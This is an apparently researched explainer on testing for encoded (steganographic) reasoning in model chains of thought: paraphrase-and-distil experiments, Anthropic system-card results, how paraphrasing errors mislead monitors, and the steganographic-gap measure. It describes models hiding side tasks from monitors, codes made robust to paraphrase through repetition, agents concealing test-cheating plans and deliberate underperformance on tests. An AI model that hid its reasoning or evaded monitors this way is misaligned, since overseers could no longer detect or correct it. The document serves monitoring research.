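1. Roger collected 10,000 chains of thought in which an early version of the model had solved a maths problem correctly.
2. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them.
3. Roger trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model to imitate the originals and another copy to imitate the paraphrases. The base model had learned to predict text but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.
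4. Both copies answered 1,500 samples from MATH, and Roger compared how often they were right on a single attempt.

A model would be most likely to develop a useful code during reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers however the model reaches them. The base model has not gone through that stage, so it can learn the code only by imitating text that contains it. If the paraphraser removed the code, only the copy trained on the originals can learn it.

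Roger's paraphraser chose its words partly at random and followed standardising rules, so it combined the two ways of removing a signal. It had to use common formatting, such as plain English and the usual notation for equations, because a base model may struggle to imitate a style it has rarely seen.

Roger also discarded both versions of a chain if the paraphrase was 25% shorter or longer than the original, which happened about 10% of the time. This filter catches paraphrases that skip or pad parts of a long text, but not ones that only get a number wrong or change the verdict.

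The two copies had very similar accuracy. Roger's later calculations imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning played no significant role in this early model's performance on MATH.

### What the other versions of the experiment add

In one variation, Roger changed the prompt slightly and had the paraphraser rewrite each chain in several chunks. These paraphrases were less consistent in style, and the copy trained on them did slightly worse. The true difference may be a little larger, because Roger did not apply the length filter to the chunked paraphrases.

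This loss may have occurred because the uneven style was harder to learn, or because paraphrasing in chunks removed more of a code. One reader of Roger's post argued that rewriting a whole text at once is more likely to preserve its patterns. For example, the paraphraser might turn every numbered list into a bulleted one, and a new model could learn the code in that form. A paraphraser that sees only one chunk at a time is less likely to make the same substitution throughout.

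Roger also trained four weaker base models. They did much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, but training on paraphrases instead of originals again made little difference. This suggests that the paraphrases were not much harder to learn from. The result is less informative about encoding, because a weak model might fail to learn a complicated code even from the original text.

Roger also deleted words at random from both the originals and the paraphrases, which should break a code that depends on exact wording. If the originals contained such a code, the deletions should have lowered accuracy more for them than for the paraphrases, which would already have lost it. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it much more, but Roger found no significant difference between originals and paraphrases. Roger still considers the result ambiguous, partly because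 base models have difficulty imitating badly damaged text. This experiment used only one of the weaker models.

The last two controls tested whether the written reasoning mattered. Roger trained models to answer with no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both groups did poorly, so the models needed the content of the reasoning and not only the extra computation from writing more words. Newer frontier models can do useful computation over meaningless text, so the counting result may not hold for them.

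### What changed in the published examples

Roger published sample paraphrases for two problems but did not measure their semantic drift. Comparing them with the originals shows that the paraphraser sometimes changed the meaning of the reasoning while keeping the mathematics intact.

| Original | Paraphrase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Actually, hang on." | "This is wrong." | A pause to check becomes a verdict |
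| The approach was "too complicated" | "This is wrong." | A complaint about the method becomes a claim of error |
| sin 30° equals ½ | sin 30° is "about" ½ | An exact value becomes approximate |
| A decision to think more carefully | "This doesn't help with X." | The model appears to reject its work, and "X" refers to nothing |

The first and third changes come from a problem that asks for the cosecant of 330°, which is 1 divided by the sine. The original model worked out the correct answer, −2, and then checked it several times. Before one of these checks, the paraphraser inserted a statement that the result was wrong. A reader of the paraphrase would think the model had found a mistake, when it had only decided to check again.

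The "X" in the last row comes from a chunked paraphrase and is presumably a placeholder that the paraphraser copied from a stock phrase in the prompt without filling it in. A short list of stock phrases may have no neutral way to say "let me check", so the paraphraser has to pick one that means something else.

The model trained on the paraphrases used the same phrase in its own work. On the cosecant problem, it correctly found that the cosine of 330° is √3/2 and the sine is −½. It could have got the answer from the sine in one step. Instead it wrote that these values were wrong, worked out the same values again and rejected them again. It justified this by falsely claiming that the cosine has to be negative in the fourth quadrant.

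The model probably learned to write "This is wrong" at points where the original model would have paused. The samples cannot prove this, because the original model also doubted correct results and Roger did not publish any output from the copy trained on unparaphrased reasoning. In this example, though, the phrase no longer reliably means that something is wrong, so the paraphraser has made the reasoning harder to interpret, the opposite of its purpose.

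None of this has to lower accuracy. The training examples all came from correct solutions, and an unnecessary rejection mostly just makes the model write more text before it reaches the answer. The test scores only the final answer, so equal accuracy shows that the paraphrases were about as useful for solving problems, not that they had the same meaning. A paraphraser could pass the test and still be unsuitable for preparing text for a monitor.

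The samples also show that accuracy is a poor measure of drift. In the cosecant problem, the chunked paraphrase kept the exact value of the sine and turned the first "hang on" into a simple decision to double-check. It was more faithful there than the whole-text paraphrase, even though training on the full set of chunked paraphrases produced a slightly less accurate model. The samples cover only two problems, so this could be chance.

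### How much encoding a small gap could hide

A paraphraser may remove only part of a code, so a small gap in accuracy could hide a larger contribution from encoded reasoning. Roger estimated the size of that contribution with a simple calculation:

value of the code = gap in accuracy ÷ share of the code removed

Roger thought it very unlikely that the paraphraser had broken less than 20% of the link between the form of the text and the reasoning. If it broke 20%, encoded reasoning would have added about 7 points of accuracy, five times the observed gap. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points, so most of the benefit would still have come from the text's plain meaning. Roger would be very concerned if a future model had a gap of about 5 points, because by the same calculation encoded reasoning could account for 25 points, around half of the benefit of reasoning.

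The calculation also multiplies the gap's sampling error by five. Roger put the standard error of each model's accuracy at about 1 point. If the two models' errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points and a 95% margin of error of about 2.8, so the true gap could be anywhere from −1.4 to 4.2 points.

| Share of the code removed | Value of the code if the gap is 1.4 points | Value if the gap is 4.2 points |
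|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Half | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| One fifth | 7 | 21 |
| One twentieth | 28 | No useful limit |

With sampling error included, Roger's limit rises from 7 points to 21, or up to about two fifths of the benefit of reasoning. The 21-point limit is somewhat too pessimistic, because both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. If only one of the two models was right on 10% of the questions, for example, the limit would be about 15 points. But both limits account only for chance variation in the answers, not for the slightly different results that training the same model twice can give.

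Roger judged the 20% figure by looking at the paraphrases rather than measuring it. Roger saw a good deal of standardisation and some random variation, but the samples also contain copied text, including a full sentence about the fourth quadrant. The light paraphraser that Anwar and colleagues tested, with a prompt they adapted from one of Anthropic's, left five of six planted signals largely readable. For a signal carried by meaning, the share removed could be close to zero, and the calculation would then give no limit.

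The calculation also assumes that removing a fifth of a code removes a fifth of its value. A fragile code might stop working after that much damage, so the gap would show its full value and Roger's limit would be too cautious. But a code might also lose almost nothing if it has enough repetition. Suppose a writer repeats each hidden bit five times and the paraphraser randomises one copy in five. A reader who takes a majority vote will misread fewer than 1% of the bits, so the gap would be close to zero even if the code were worth a lot.

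Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems unlikely to use this kind of repetition, because its reinforcement learning did not include a paraphraser and so created no pressure to make a code survive paraphrasing. Training a model alongside a paraphraser would create that pressure.

Roger also suggests that a small amount of visible reasoning may provide most of the 50-point benefit, so a 7-point contribution could represent a larger share of the model's reasoning than it seems to. Roger was unsure how much this undermines the argument, because the main concern was whether a model can reason about something without revealing any of it.

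### Why both outcomes are ambiguous

The gap in accuracy combines several effects:

gap = loss from removing the code + loss from drift − gain from an easier style

If the new style is harder to learn, the last term is negative and widens the gap. The test measures only the total, so each outcome has both an innocent and a worrying explanation.

| Accuracy of the copy trained on paraphrases | If there was no load-bearing code | If there was one |
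|---|---|---|
| About equal | The paraphrases kept what the model needed | The paraphraser left the code usable, or another effect made up for its loss |
| Lower | Drift or an unfamiliar style made the text harder to learn from | The paraphraser removed the code |

Roger acknowledges that style can produce a false alarm, so the paraphraser was told to use common formatting. But that instruction could also hide a real code, because the base model may learn more from the paraphrases than from the originals if they are closer to the text it learned from. Suppose a code adds 10 points and the paraphraser removes half of it, which lowers the score by 5. Drift lowers it by another 2, but the easier style raises it by 6. The gap is then only 1 point. Even with Roger's cautious factor of five, the estimate would be 5 points, half of what the code really adds.

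Drift alone has the opposite effect. It widens the gap, which makes a code look more valuable than it is. A near-zero gap is therefore more convincing, unless a gain from style offsets the accuracy lost to drift. Testing a paraphraser on reasoning known to contain no code would show the combined effect of drift and style on accuracy.

A new model might also learn a code that the paraphraser had altered but not removed. This was the main worry of the reader who objected to whole-text paraphrasing, who asked how the test could distinguish a code that survived from one that never existed. Roger agreed that this was a concern and hoped that the paraphraser had standardised or randomised enough of the text to prevent it, but conceded that it was unclear how close the paraphrases came to a reversible substitution.

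The two copies could also be equally accurate because the training was too short for either to learn the code, regardless of what the paraphraser did. But then the copy trained on the originals should do clearly worse than the model that wrote them, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that difference was small. The test therefore needs scores for the original model and both copies. The same check casts doubt on the results from the weaker base models, whose accuracy was much lower.

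Even with a perfect paraphraser, the test could show only that a new model does not need the code, not that the original model never used it. Encoded reasoning might help a model discover good methods during reinforcement learning, which a new model could then learn in plain language. Roger noted that a model trained on the paraphrases might therefore be better than one trained by reinforcement learning without any encoding. He thought it would be surprising for a code to be useful during learning and unnecessary afterwards. This may become less surprising as base models improve, because a stronger model can do more of the missing reasoning internally.

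Some readers questioned using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the paraphraser because it comes from the same developer as the model under test and so might recognise the code and preserve it. Roger agreed that the choice was not ideal but doubted that Sonnet could do this. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku was not a practical alternative because it was very hard to get it to paraphrase long texts at all.

Roger chose mathematics because a test based on accuracy needs a field where written reasoning greatly improves the answers, and mathematics is the main one. Developers also use a great deal of reinforcement learning on mathematics, and English may be an inefficient way to write down intermediate results. Some people had therefore expected even mild limits on length to produce a lot of hidden reasoning, and Roger thinks the experiment mostly rules that out. However, all the chains of thought in the test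 came from a model with a fairly generous thinking allowance. Roger agreed that it would be worth repeating the test with a smaller allowance, and that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning would be more interesting to test.

A direct way to reduce the ambiguity is to plant a code and check whether the test detects it. Without such a run, nobody knows how large a gap real encoding would cause. Another option is to measure the steganographic gap, which is how much more a text helps a reader who knows the code than a comparable reader who doesn't. This measurement doesn't require a paraphraser.

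### The test in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has since repeated the test on much stronger models. It reported the results in three system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, under the heading "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking". These were the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that only selected partners could use.

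| Model tested | Card published | Chains of thought | Paraphraser | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, new prompt | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, same as for Opus 4.6 | Internal maths benchmark |

AIME is a demanding American mathematics competition for school students. In each test, the models attempted every problem 16 times. All three cards describe the performance of the two copies as "very similar".

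On maths problems, at least, the copy of Mythos Preview trained on paraphrases kept up with the copy trained on the originals, even though a much weaker model wrote the paraphrases. That model could easily have damaged reasoning it did not fully understand.

Getting similar results in three tests makes it less likely that any one of them was a fluke, but the tests share most of their assumptions, so the repetition does little to check those. The statistical precision is also limited. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, which gives 480 answers per model. If 90% of the answers were right and each was independent, the difference between two models would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points. Roger's calculation multiplies the difference by five, which raises the margin to about 19 points. With so few problems, the results may also be a poor guide to how the models do on others.

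For Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed both the paraphraser and its prompt because the earlier version more often repeated large chunks of the original. This change makes the two later tests stronger. The evidence from Roger's experiment and the test of Opus 4.5 is weaker because both used the older paraphraser, and any encoded reasoning in the text it copied would have survived.

Anthropic concludes from the results that whatever the paraphraser failed to preserve did not contribute meaningfully to the model's performance. This follows fairly directly, unless gains from style hid a loss in performance. Anthropic also concludes that most of the information the model uses on maths tasks is likely to be understandable to humans. This depends on the further assumption that paraphrasing would have erased most hidden information, which Anthropic states in the cards but does not test.

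In each case, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the model because the experiment was expensive. It argues that encoded reasoning would develop gradually and that these versions had already been through most of their training. This is reasonable but not certain, because in experiments by Schulz and colleagues some models learned to hide information within a few dozen to a hundred steps of reinforcement learning, although they were directly rewarded for doing so.

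Anthropic also trained these models in a way that gave them little incentive to hide their reasoning. It did not reward or penalise Opus 4.5 for the content of its reasoning during reinforcement learning. It tried to do the same with Opus 4.6, but a technical error let the content affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. The results therefore provide little evidence about models whose developers penalise unwanted reasoning.

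All three tests were also limited to maths problems that the model had solved without tools, so they left out the work of agents, which involves many arbitrary choices that could carry a code. The tests could miss a code that a model uses only rarely, for example to hide a plan, because that code would not affect its maths scores.

A model can also hide information from a monitor without encoding it. In a separate test for Opus 4.6, Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task without alerting a weaker model monitoring them. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, an outside commentary on the card, called this drop troubling but took the paraphrase test as a sign that nothing important had been lost. The two findings are compatible. Anthropic cautions that Mythos Preview's reasoning,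 too, may leave out information a monitor needs, even if nothing in it is encoded.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) still had a section on ruling out encoded reasoning, beside tests of how well the model could control its chain of thought. The contents lists of three later Anthropic *System Cards* have no section with such a title: those for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). The missing heading does not prove that Anthropic stopped running the test.

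The later models would be informative subjects for this test. Anthropic describes the reasoning of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and difficult language. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. But dense reasoning would also make the results harder to interpret, because a weaker paraphraser is more likely to misinterpret it. A gap in accuracy could come from a code, from errors in paraphrasing jargon, or from both.

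## How paraphrasing errors mislead a monitor

The paraphrase-and-distil test averages over hundreds or thousands of answers, so a few garbled sentences hardly affect its result. A monitor judges one transcript at a time, and the decisive evidence may be a single sentence. If the paraphraser changes that sentence, the monitor can miss misbehaviour or flag misbehaviour that never happened.

### From a changed sentence to a wrong verdict

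Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests and writes, "The test only compares the last line, so I can print the expected value and skip the calculation." A paraphraser might shorten this to "I can simplify the program so that it prints the expected value." The paraphrase omits the plan to cheat, and nothing in it suggests that anything is missing. The agent may mention such a plan only once in a long transcript.

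A paraphraser can also keep the plan but make it sound milder. If "I'll hide this from the user" becomes "I won't go into this with the user", a monitor may mistake concealment for brevity. Safety training could make such changes more likely, because it teaches models to be careful about repeating harmful content.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how safety training affects the way models report sources. They had models summarise 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models had learned in one version and contradicted it in the other. Every model reported the contradicting claims less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Larger models often did worse. For example, the gap was 7 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 26 points with 70 billion.

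On documents with unsafe or prejudiced claims, one version of Tulu 3 stated the opposite of the source 46.9% of the time without signaling the change, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time. Instructing the models to be faithful helped most of them but made five of the fifteen worse.

These documents made false claims, which differ from the harmful plans a monitor looks for in chains of thought. The closest match to reasoning text may be a second test by Zahraei and colleagues, which used 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When summarising the posts directly, seven models misreported 37% to 46% of them, mostly by weakening the claims and almost never by reversing them. Reasoning text is also informal and often tentative, so paraphrasers may soften its claims more often than they reverse them.

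When a paraphraser turns a doubt into a definite statement, the monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. An agent might write "Deleting the failing tests would be quickest, but would the user accept that?" If the paraphrase reads "Deleting the failing tests is quickest", the agent seems to have decided to cheat. But if "I'm not sure I have permission to open this file" becomes "I have permission to open this file", the monitor can't see that the agent may lack permission. The stray "This is wrong" in Anthropic's paraphrases is a milder case that would make a monitor think the model had found an error.

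A paraphraser that misunderstands technical language can make an innocent text look guilty by choosing a synonym with the wrong connotation, even if it doesn't invent any events. For example, an agent might plan to fill a database with "dummy records", which are harmless placeholders. A paraphrase that says the agent will "fabricate the records" suggests fraud. Similarly, "bypass the cache" could become "get around the safeguard".

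Paraphrasing strange language into fluent prose can also remove a warning sign. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a human can read and follow a model's reasoning, since a decline could be an early sign that monitoring is becoming less reliable. If researchers measured only the paraphrases, the score could stay high while the original became unreadable. The paraphraser may also misinterpret a strangely worded passage, and the wrong version will read as smoothly as a correct one.

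Sometimes the paraphraser refuses to rewrite the text or returns only a fragment. The monitor may then have little evidence beyond the model's actions and final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer did not, so a monitor that saw only the answer would have missed that acknowledgement.

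When a paraphraser refuses, the monitor can at least detect that something is missing. But if the monitor skips refused transcripts, it would miss many of the most alarming ones, since alarming content triggers refusals. Treating every refusal as an alarm would flag many people with legitimate questions about topics such as poisons or computer viruses.

### A worked example

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% are bad. When it reads the originals, it catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

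Now suppose the monitor reads paraphrases instead. The paraphraser removes the suspicious detail from 10% of the bad transcripts and adds one to 1% of the good ones. Assume the monitor misses every bad transcript that has lost its suspicious detail, and that an added detail is as likely to trigger an alarm as a real one.

- Of the 100 bad transcripts, 90 keep the telling detail. The monitor catches 90% of those, or 81.
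- Of the 9,900 good transcripts, 99 gain a suspicious detail, and the monitor flags 90% of them, or about 89. It also flags 1% of the other 9,801, or about 98. That makes about 187 false alarms.

| | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts caught | 90 | 81 |
| False alarms | 99 | 187 |
| All alarms | 189 | 268 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 48% | 30% |

Added details cause most of the drop in the share of alarms that are real, although the paraphraser adds them at a tenth of the rate at which it removes real ones. The share would be 45% if the paraphraser only removed details and 32% if it only added them. Good transcripts outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, so even a rare error in the good ones creates many false alarms.

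The extra alarms can also cause more misses. If reviewers have time for only 189 alarms and pick them at random from the 268, they will find about 57 bad transcripts instead of 90. Real misbehaviour may also be much rarer than 1%. If one transcript in a thousand were bad, paraphrasing errors would reduce the share of alarms that are real from about 8% to 4%.

A detection rate of 90% may be optimistic. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested five versions of a monitor on chains of thought from models swayed by something in their instructions. When the influence was implicit, the monitors detected it in 4% to 23% of cases in one setting and 14% to 20% in another. At least one of the five flagged it in only 27% and 21% of cases, compared with 88% and 62% when the influence was explicit.

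This could make paraphrasing errors relatively more harmful, because the suspicious details a paraphraser adds are explicit, while the real evidence may be subtle. Suppose the monitor catches only 20% of the bad transcripts but still reacts to 90% of the added details. If the other rates stay the same, the share of alarms that are real falls from 17% to 9%.

### How monitors have done on altered reasoning

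There is little direct evidence of how large these errors are. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a monitor's verdicts on the same reasoning before and after a paraphrase meant to preserve its meaning.

*A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) comes closest to testing how paraphrasing errors mislead a monitor. It examines reward hacks, in which an agent earns credit for a task without doing it as intended. The agent's actions alone revealed about 77% of the hacks. On the other 23%, the monitor was easily misled when only the wording of the reasoning changed. The rewording was a deliberate attack, so this result probably overstates how much an ordinary paraphraser would mislead the monitor.

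This result suggests that drift would matter most when the same action could be innocent or dishonest, because the monitor then depends on the agent's reasoning to tell which it is. By contrast, a monitor can detect that an agent deleted a file without an accurate account of why. An average over all cases can hide a serious loss of accuracy on the ambiguous ones. For example, if a monitor caught 90% of all hacks and paraphrasing halved its success on the 23% that are ambiguous, its overall detection rate would fall only to about 80%.

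Paraphrasing might help a monitor if it shortens a long transcript. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that monitors with less information often did better than monitors with the full record of reasoning and actions, and that extracting passages before judging them raised detection by 16.8 percentage points in one setting. But extraction can copy the original wording, so a monitor could get this benefit without semantic drift.

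The original wording can be useful evidence. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks that require learning something about a model from its chain of thought, such as predicting its future actions. Simple methods, including counts of how often words appear, often did better than a language model reading the text. A paraphraser that replaces much of the vocabulary would change those counts, even if it kept every fact. A method tuned on the original text may therefore not work on paraphrases, though word counts might still be useful if researchers recalculated them on the paraphrased text.

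### The summaries that companies show

Outside monitors often cannot see the original reasoning. They have to use the provider's summary, which omits much more than a paraphrase should.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, API users never receive the raw chain of thought. A different model writes a summary, which Anthropic says preserves the key ideas. The summary is off by default on many models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for a model's reasoning in saved session logs and finding an encrypted block with no readable text.

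OpenAI also shows summaries of its hosted models' reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of tools for governing AI systems, therefore calls outsiders' ability to monitor these models "structurally LIMITED". According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), Google provides summaries for Gemini 3, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral provide their models' raw reasoning.

Some summaries leave out harmful content on purpose. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), a guide for people who run its open-weight models, recommends showing users a summary from a model that "reviews and blocks harmful content". This is a sensible way to protect users, but it could remove the content a monitor needs to detect. If such a summary contains no harmful content, that is only weak evidence that the reasoning contained none.

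A monitor often has no reasoning summary to read. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The summaries were empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under three prompts, although the models had spent thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) on reasoning. The researchers did not evaluate the summaries because these might not represent the reasoning accurately.

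A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* described missing o3 summaries as "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the request includes tools. A monitor might need the summaries most in these cases, because tools let a model act on files, websites and other systems. The reply also promised improvements, and newer models may behave differently.

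These limits apply mainly to outsiders. A developer can give its own monitors the original text, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues for doing so because reading chains of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. A test that relies on summaries is therefore weak evidence of how well the developer's own monitors work.

### Who pays for each mistake

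Misbehaviour that a monitor misses can harm a company whose agent has faked its test results, or people outside the conversation who never agreed to rely on the model. A developer may also treat the lack of alarms as evidence that the model is safe and give it more freedom.

A false alarm caused by a paraphrasing error can stop an agent in the middle of legitimate work. The developer may then spend time investigating the agent, or retrain it to remove a tendency it never had. If the developer penalises the reasoning that the monitor flagged, training could teach the agent to avoid harmless phrases or to write down less of what it is doing, which would make later monitoring harder.

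Paraphrasing errors can also lead to false accusations against users, because a chain of thought often restates what the user wants. A paraphraser could turn "The user wants to check whether the lock can be opened without a key" into "The user wants to break in". If the provider suspends the account, the user may be unable to contest the accusation, having seen neither the paraphrase nor the original. Locksmiths, security researchers and toxicologists would probably face more of these errors than most people, since their ordinary vocabulary sounds alarming out of context.

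The balance between missed misbehaviour and false alarms also depends on the paraphraser. In the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, vague rewriting favoured approval. A monitor that needs specific evidence to raise an alarm might likewise miss more misbehaviour after vague rewriting, while one that treats vagueness as suspicious might raise more false alarms.

### Keeping the original beside the paraphrase

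Keeping the original reasoning lets a reviewer check an accusation before acting on it. In the worked example, comparing all 268 alarms with the originals would let reviewers dismiss the 89 that came from the paraphraser's additions. The accused user or the model's developer could also point to what the model wrote. Keeping the original is technically simple, and OpenAI's format for gpt-oss can already return the raw reasoning and a summary together.

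Having the original transcript helps much less with missed cases, because nobody has a reason to open it when the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor in the example leaves 9,732 transcripts unflagged, and 19 of them are bad. A random sample of 500 unflagged transcripts would contain about one of the 19 on average.

A second monitor could read every original, and either monitor could raise an alarm. In the example, this would catch the nine bad transcripts that the paraphraser hid. But once reviewers dismissed the 89 false alarms the paraphraser caused, the result would be the same as having one monitor read the originals with no paraphraser.

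A paraphrase is useful to a monitor only if the original could mislead it, for example through a hidden message that a model would respond to. Giving the monitor both texts at once would expose it to any such message. Running the monitor separately on each text and sending disagreements to a person is safer, because a person is less likely to be swayed by a code meant for a model. The person would then have to work out whether the original contains a hidden message or the paraphraser made a mistake.

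This check also requires a readable original. If a model reasons in its own dialect, the reviewer can't tell whether a fluent paraphrase is correct. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* proposes training a separate translator for such text and using it only for monitoring. But it lists ensuring that the translation is faithful to the reasoning, and not merely plausible, as an unsolved problem.

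### Giving the two texts to different readers

A developer can avoid much of the problem by sending the paraphrase to the reasoning model and the original to the monitor. The paraphrasing still disrupts any encoded reasoning. The monitor receives the model's own text, including expressions of doubt, odd wording and alarming remarks, so the paraphraser cannot delete evidence from the monitor's copy or add incriminating statements the model never made.

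Unlike paraphrases used as a defense, Anthropic's summaries are never given to the thinking model, so they cannot disrupt encoded reasoning. Outside readers still get any errors the summaries contain.

If the monitor reads the original reasoning and the agent reads the paraphrase, the monitor is still exposed to any hidden message in the original. Paraphrasing errors can also still change the agent's reasoning and cause harm that the monitor will misunderstand. Suppose an agent writes "Don't delete the backup", the paraphraser drops "Don't", and the agent reads the new version and deletes the backup. A monitor with only the original would see the agent state the right plan and then do the opposite, which looks like deception. To find out that the paraphraser caused the deletion, an investigator would need both the text the agent wrote and the paraphrase it read.

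## Building and checking paraphrasers that keep the meaning

A developer who wants to improve a paraphraser has to know how much hidden information it removes and how much it changes the meaning. A decoder's accuracy alone doesn't separate these effects, because a decoder can fail either when the code is gone or when the text no longer makes sense. Anwar and colleagues therefore compare the decoder with a second reader who doesn't know the code.

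### The steganographic gap

They call the reader who knows the code the receiver, and a comparable reader who doesn't know it the sentinel. Each reader answers the same question with and without the text. The difference in accuracy is that reader's gain, written I_rec for the receiver and I_sen for the sentinel.

steganographic gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalised gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

The normalised gap is the share of the text's value to the receiver that the sentinel can't use. In the formal definition, each accuracy is the best that any reader of that kind could achieve, which researchers can only estimate from the readers they have.

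For one test, Anwar and colleagues trained small models to track a coin through a series of flips. One model used plain words, a second used one code word for each side of the coin, and a third used two for each side, including the second model's words. The third model gained 0.52 from its own reasoning, and the second, acting as the sentinel, gained 0.37 from the same text. The gap is 0.15, and the normalised gap is 1 − 0.37/0.52, or 0.29. With the plain-word model as the sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92.

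Subtracting each model's accuracy without the text doesn't fully correct for differences in ability. On school maths problems with fully readable reasoning, reading the text raised a 3-billion-parameter sentinel's accuracy from 15% to 93% and a 14-billion-parameter receiver's from 32% to 91%. The weaker model had more to gain, so the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's was −19 points. This gap was still slightly negative when a cipher hid a quarter of the words from the sentinel, so a weak sentinel can make partly hidden reasoning look fully readable.

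### Using the gap to check a paraphraser

In the loan experiment, the summary is the only evidence either reader has, so the gap is the difference in their accuracy, which the table gives in percentage points.

| Signal | Original | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings (layout) | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Lists (layout) | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| Synonyms (wording) | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Grammar (wording) | 27 | −23 | −21 |
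| Coverage (meaning) | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Slant (meaning) | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The gap was positive for all six signals before paraphrasing, and paraphrasing hardly changed it for the two meaning signals. Anwar and colleagues interpret a falling or negative gap as a sign that the paraphraser disrupted the code.

However, the code may still be present when the gap is negative. A receiver who knows everything the sentinel knows could always ignore the code, so the best receiver can't do worse than the sentinel. A gap of −32 points means that the decoder was using the paraphrases badly. Its reversed answers on the synonym signal showed that the paraphrases still contained some information.

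The 13-point figure for headings may be too high for the opposite reason. It is the decoder's 61% minus the sentinel's accuracy of about 48%, which was low because the style was unfamiliar. The gap would disappear if rewriting the heavy paraphrases in the sentinel's own style raised its accuracy as much as it did for the originals.

The gap also does not measure semantic drift. A paraphraser that returned empty text would leave no gap, so researchers should report both gains as well. The gains can also miss drift. The sentinel's accuracy on the encoded summaries varied by at most 2.7 points across the original, light and heavy versions, although the judge found damage in 16% of the heavy versions.

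### What the gap requires

To measure the gap, researchers must give the same text to both readers and observe their answers safely. Outsiders who receive only a provider's summary can't do this with the original reasoning. Researchers can also measure only the effects of the hidden message that appear during the test, so they would miss an instruction that the receiver acts on weeks later.

Choosing a sentinel is difficult because a low score can have several causes. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 5,000 examples of enciphered reasoning and tested whether other models could recover a secret from its text. The normalised gap was 0.10 with ordinary GPT-4.1 as the sentinel and 0.65 with GPT-5. GPT-5 often returned an empty response when given the cipher, which is scored the same as being unable to read it. Comparing several capable sentinels helps rule out such causes. Giving a sentinel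 more time to reason can also narrow the gap, because it may work out the code.

Whether a test detects hidden reasoning depends as much on the question asked as on the reader. In another test, Anwar and colleagues enciphered all the words in solutions to school maths problems but left the numbers readable. When asked for the answer to the problem, the receiver and the sentinel scored less than 1 point apart. When asked whether the reasoning mentioned being tested, the receiver was right 95% of the time and the sentinel 50%, which is chance. Someone who tested only the maths answers would have concluded that nothing was hidden.

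Asking more questions helps but can't guarantee that a text has no hidden message. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, a text could carry a hidden message that is irrelevant to all of them. A message might also be useful only when combined with a fact that is available in deployment but missing from the test. And a model that recognises the test could deliberately answer badly as the receiver, which would shrink the gap.

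### A paraphraser trained to close the gap

Anwar and colleagues also used the gap as a training signal. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning to paraphrase the coin-flip reasoning that used two code words per side. They prompted the model to remove code words while keeping the reasoning intact. They rewarded it for a small gap and penalised it when the receiver was right with the original text but wrong with the paraphrase. For comparison, they trained a second paraphraser without the reward for closing the gap.

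| Text | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.512 | 0.035 | 0.931 |
| Paraphraser trained without the gap reward | 0.512 | 0.045 | 0.912 |
| Paraphraser trained with the gap reward | 0.511 | 0.480 | 0.061 |

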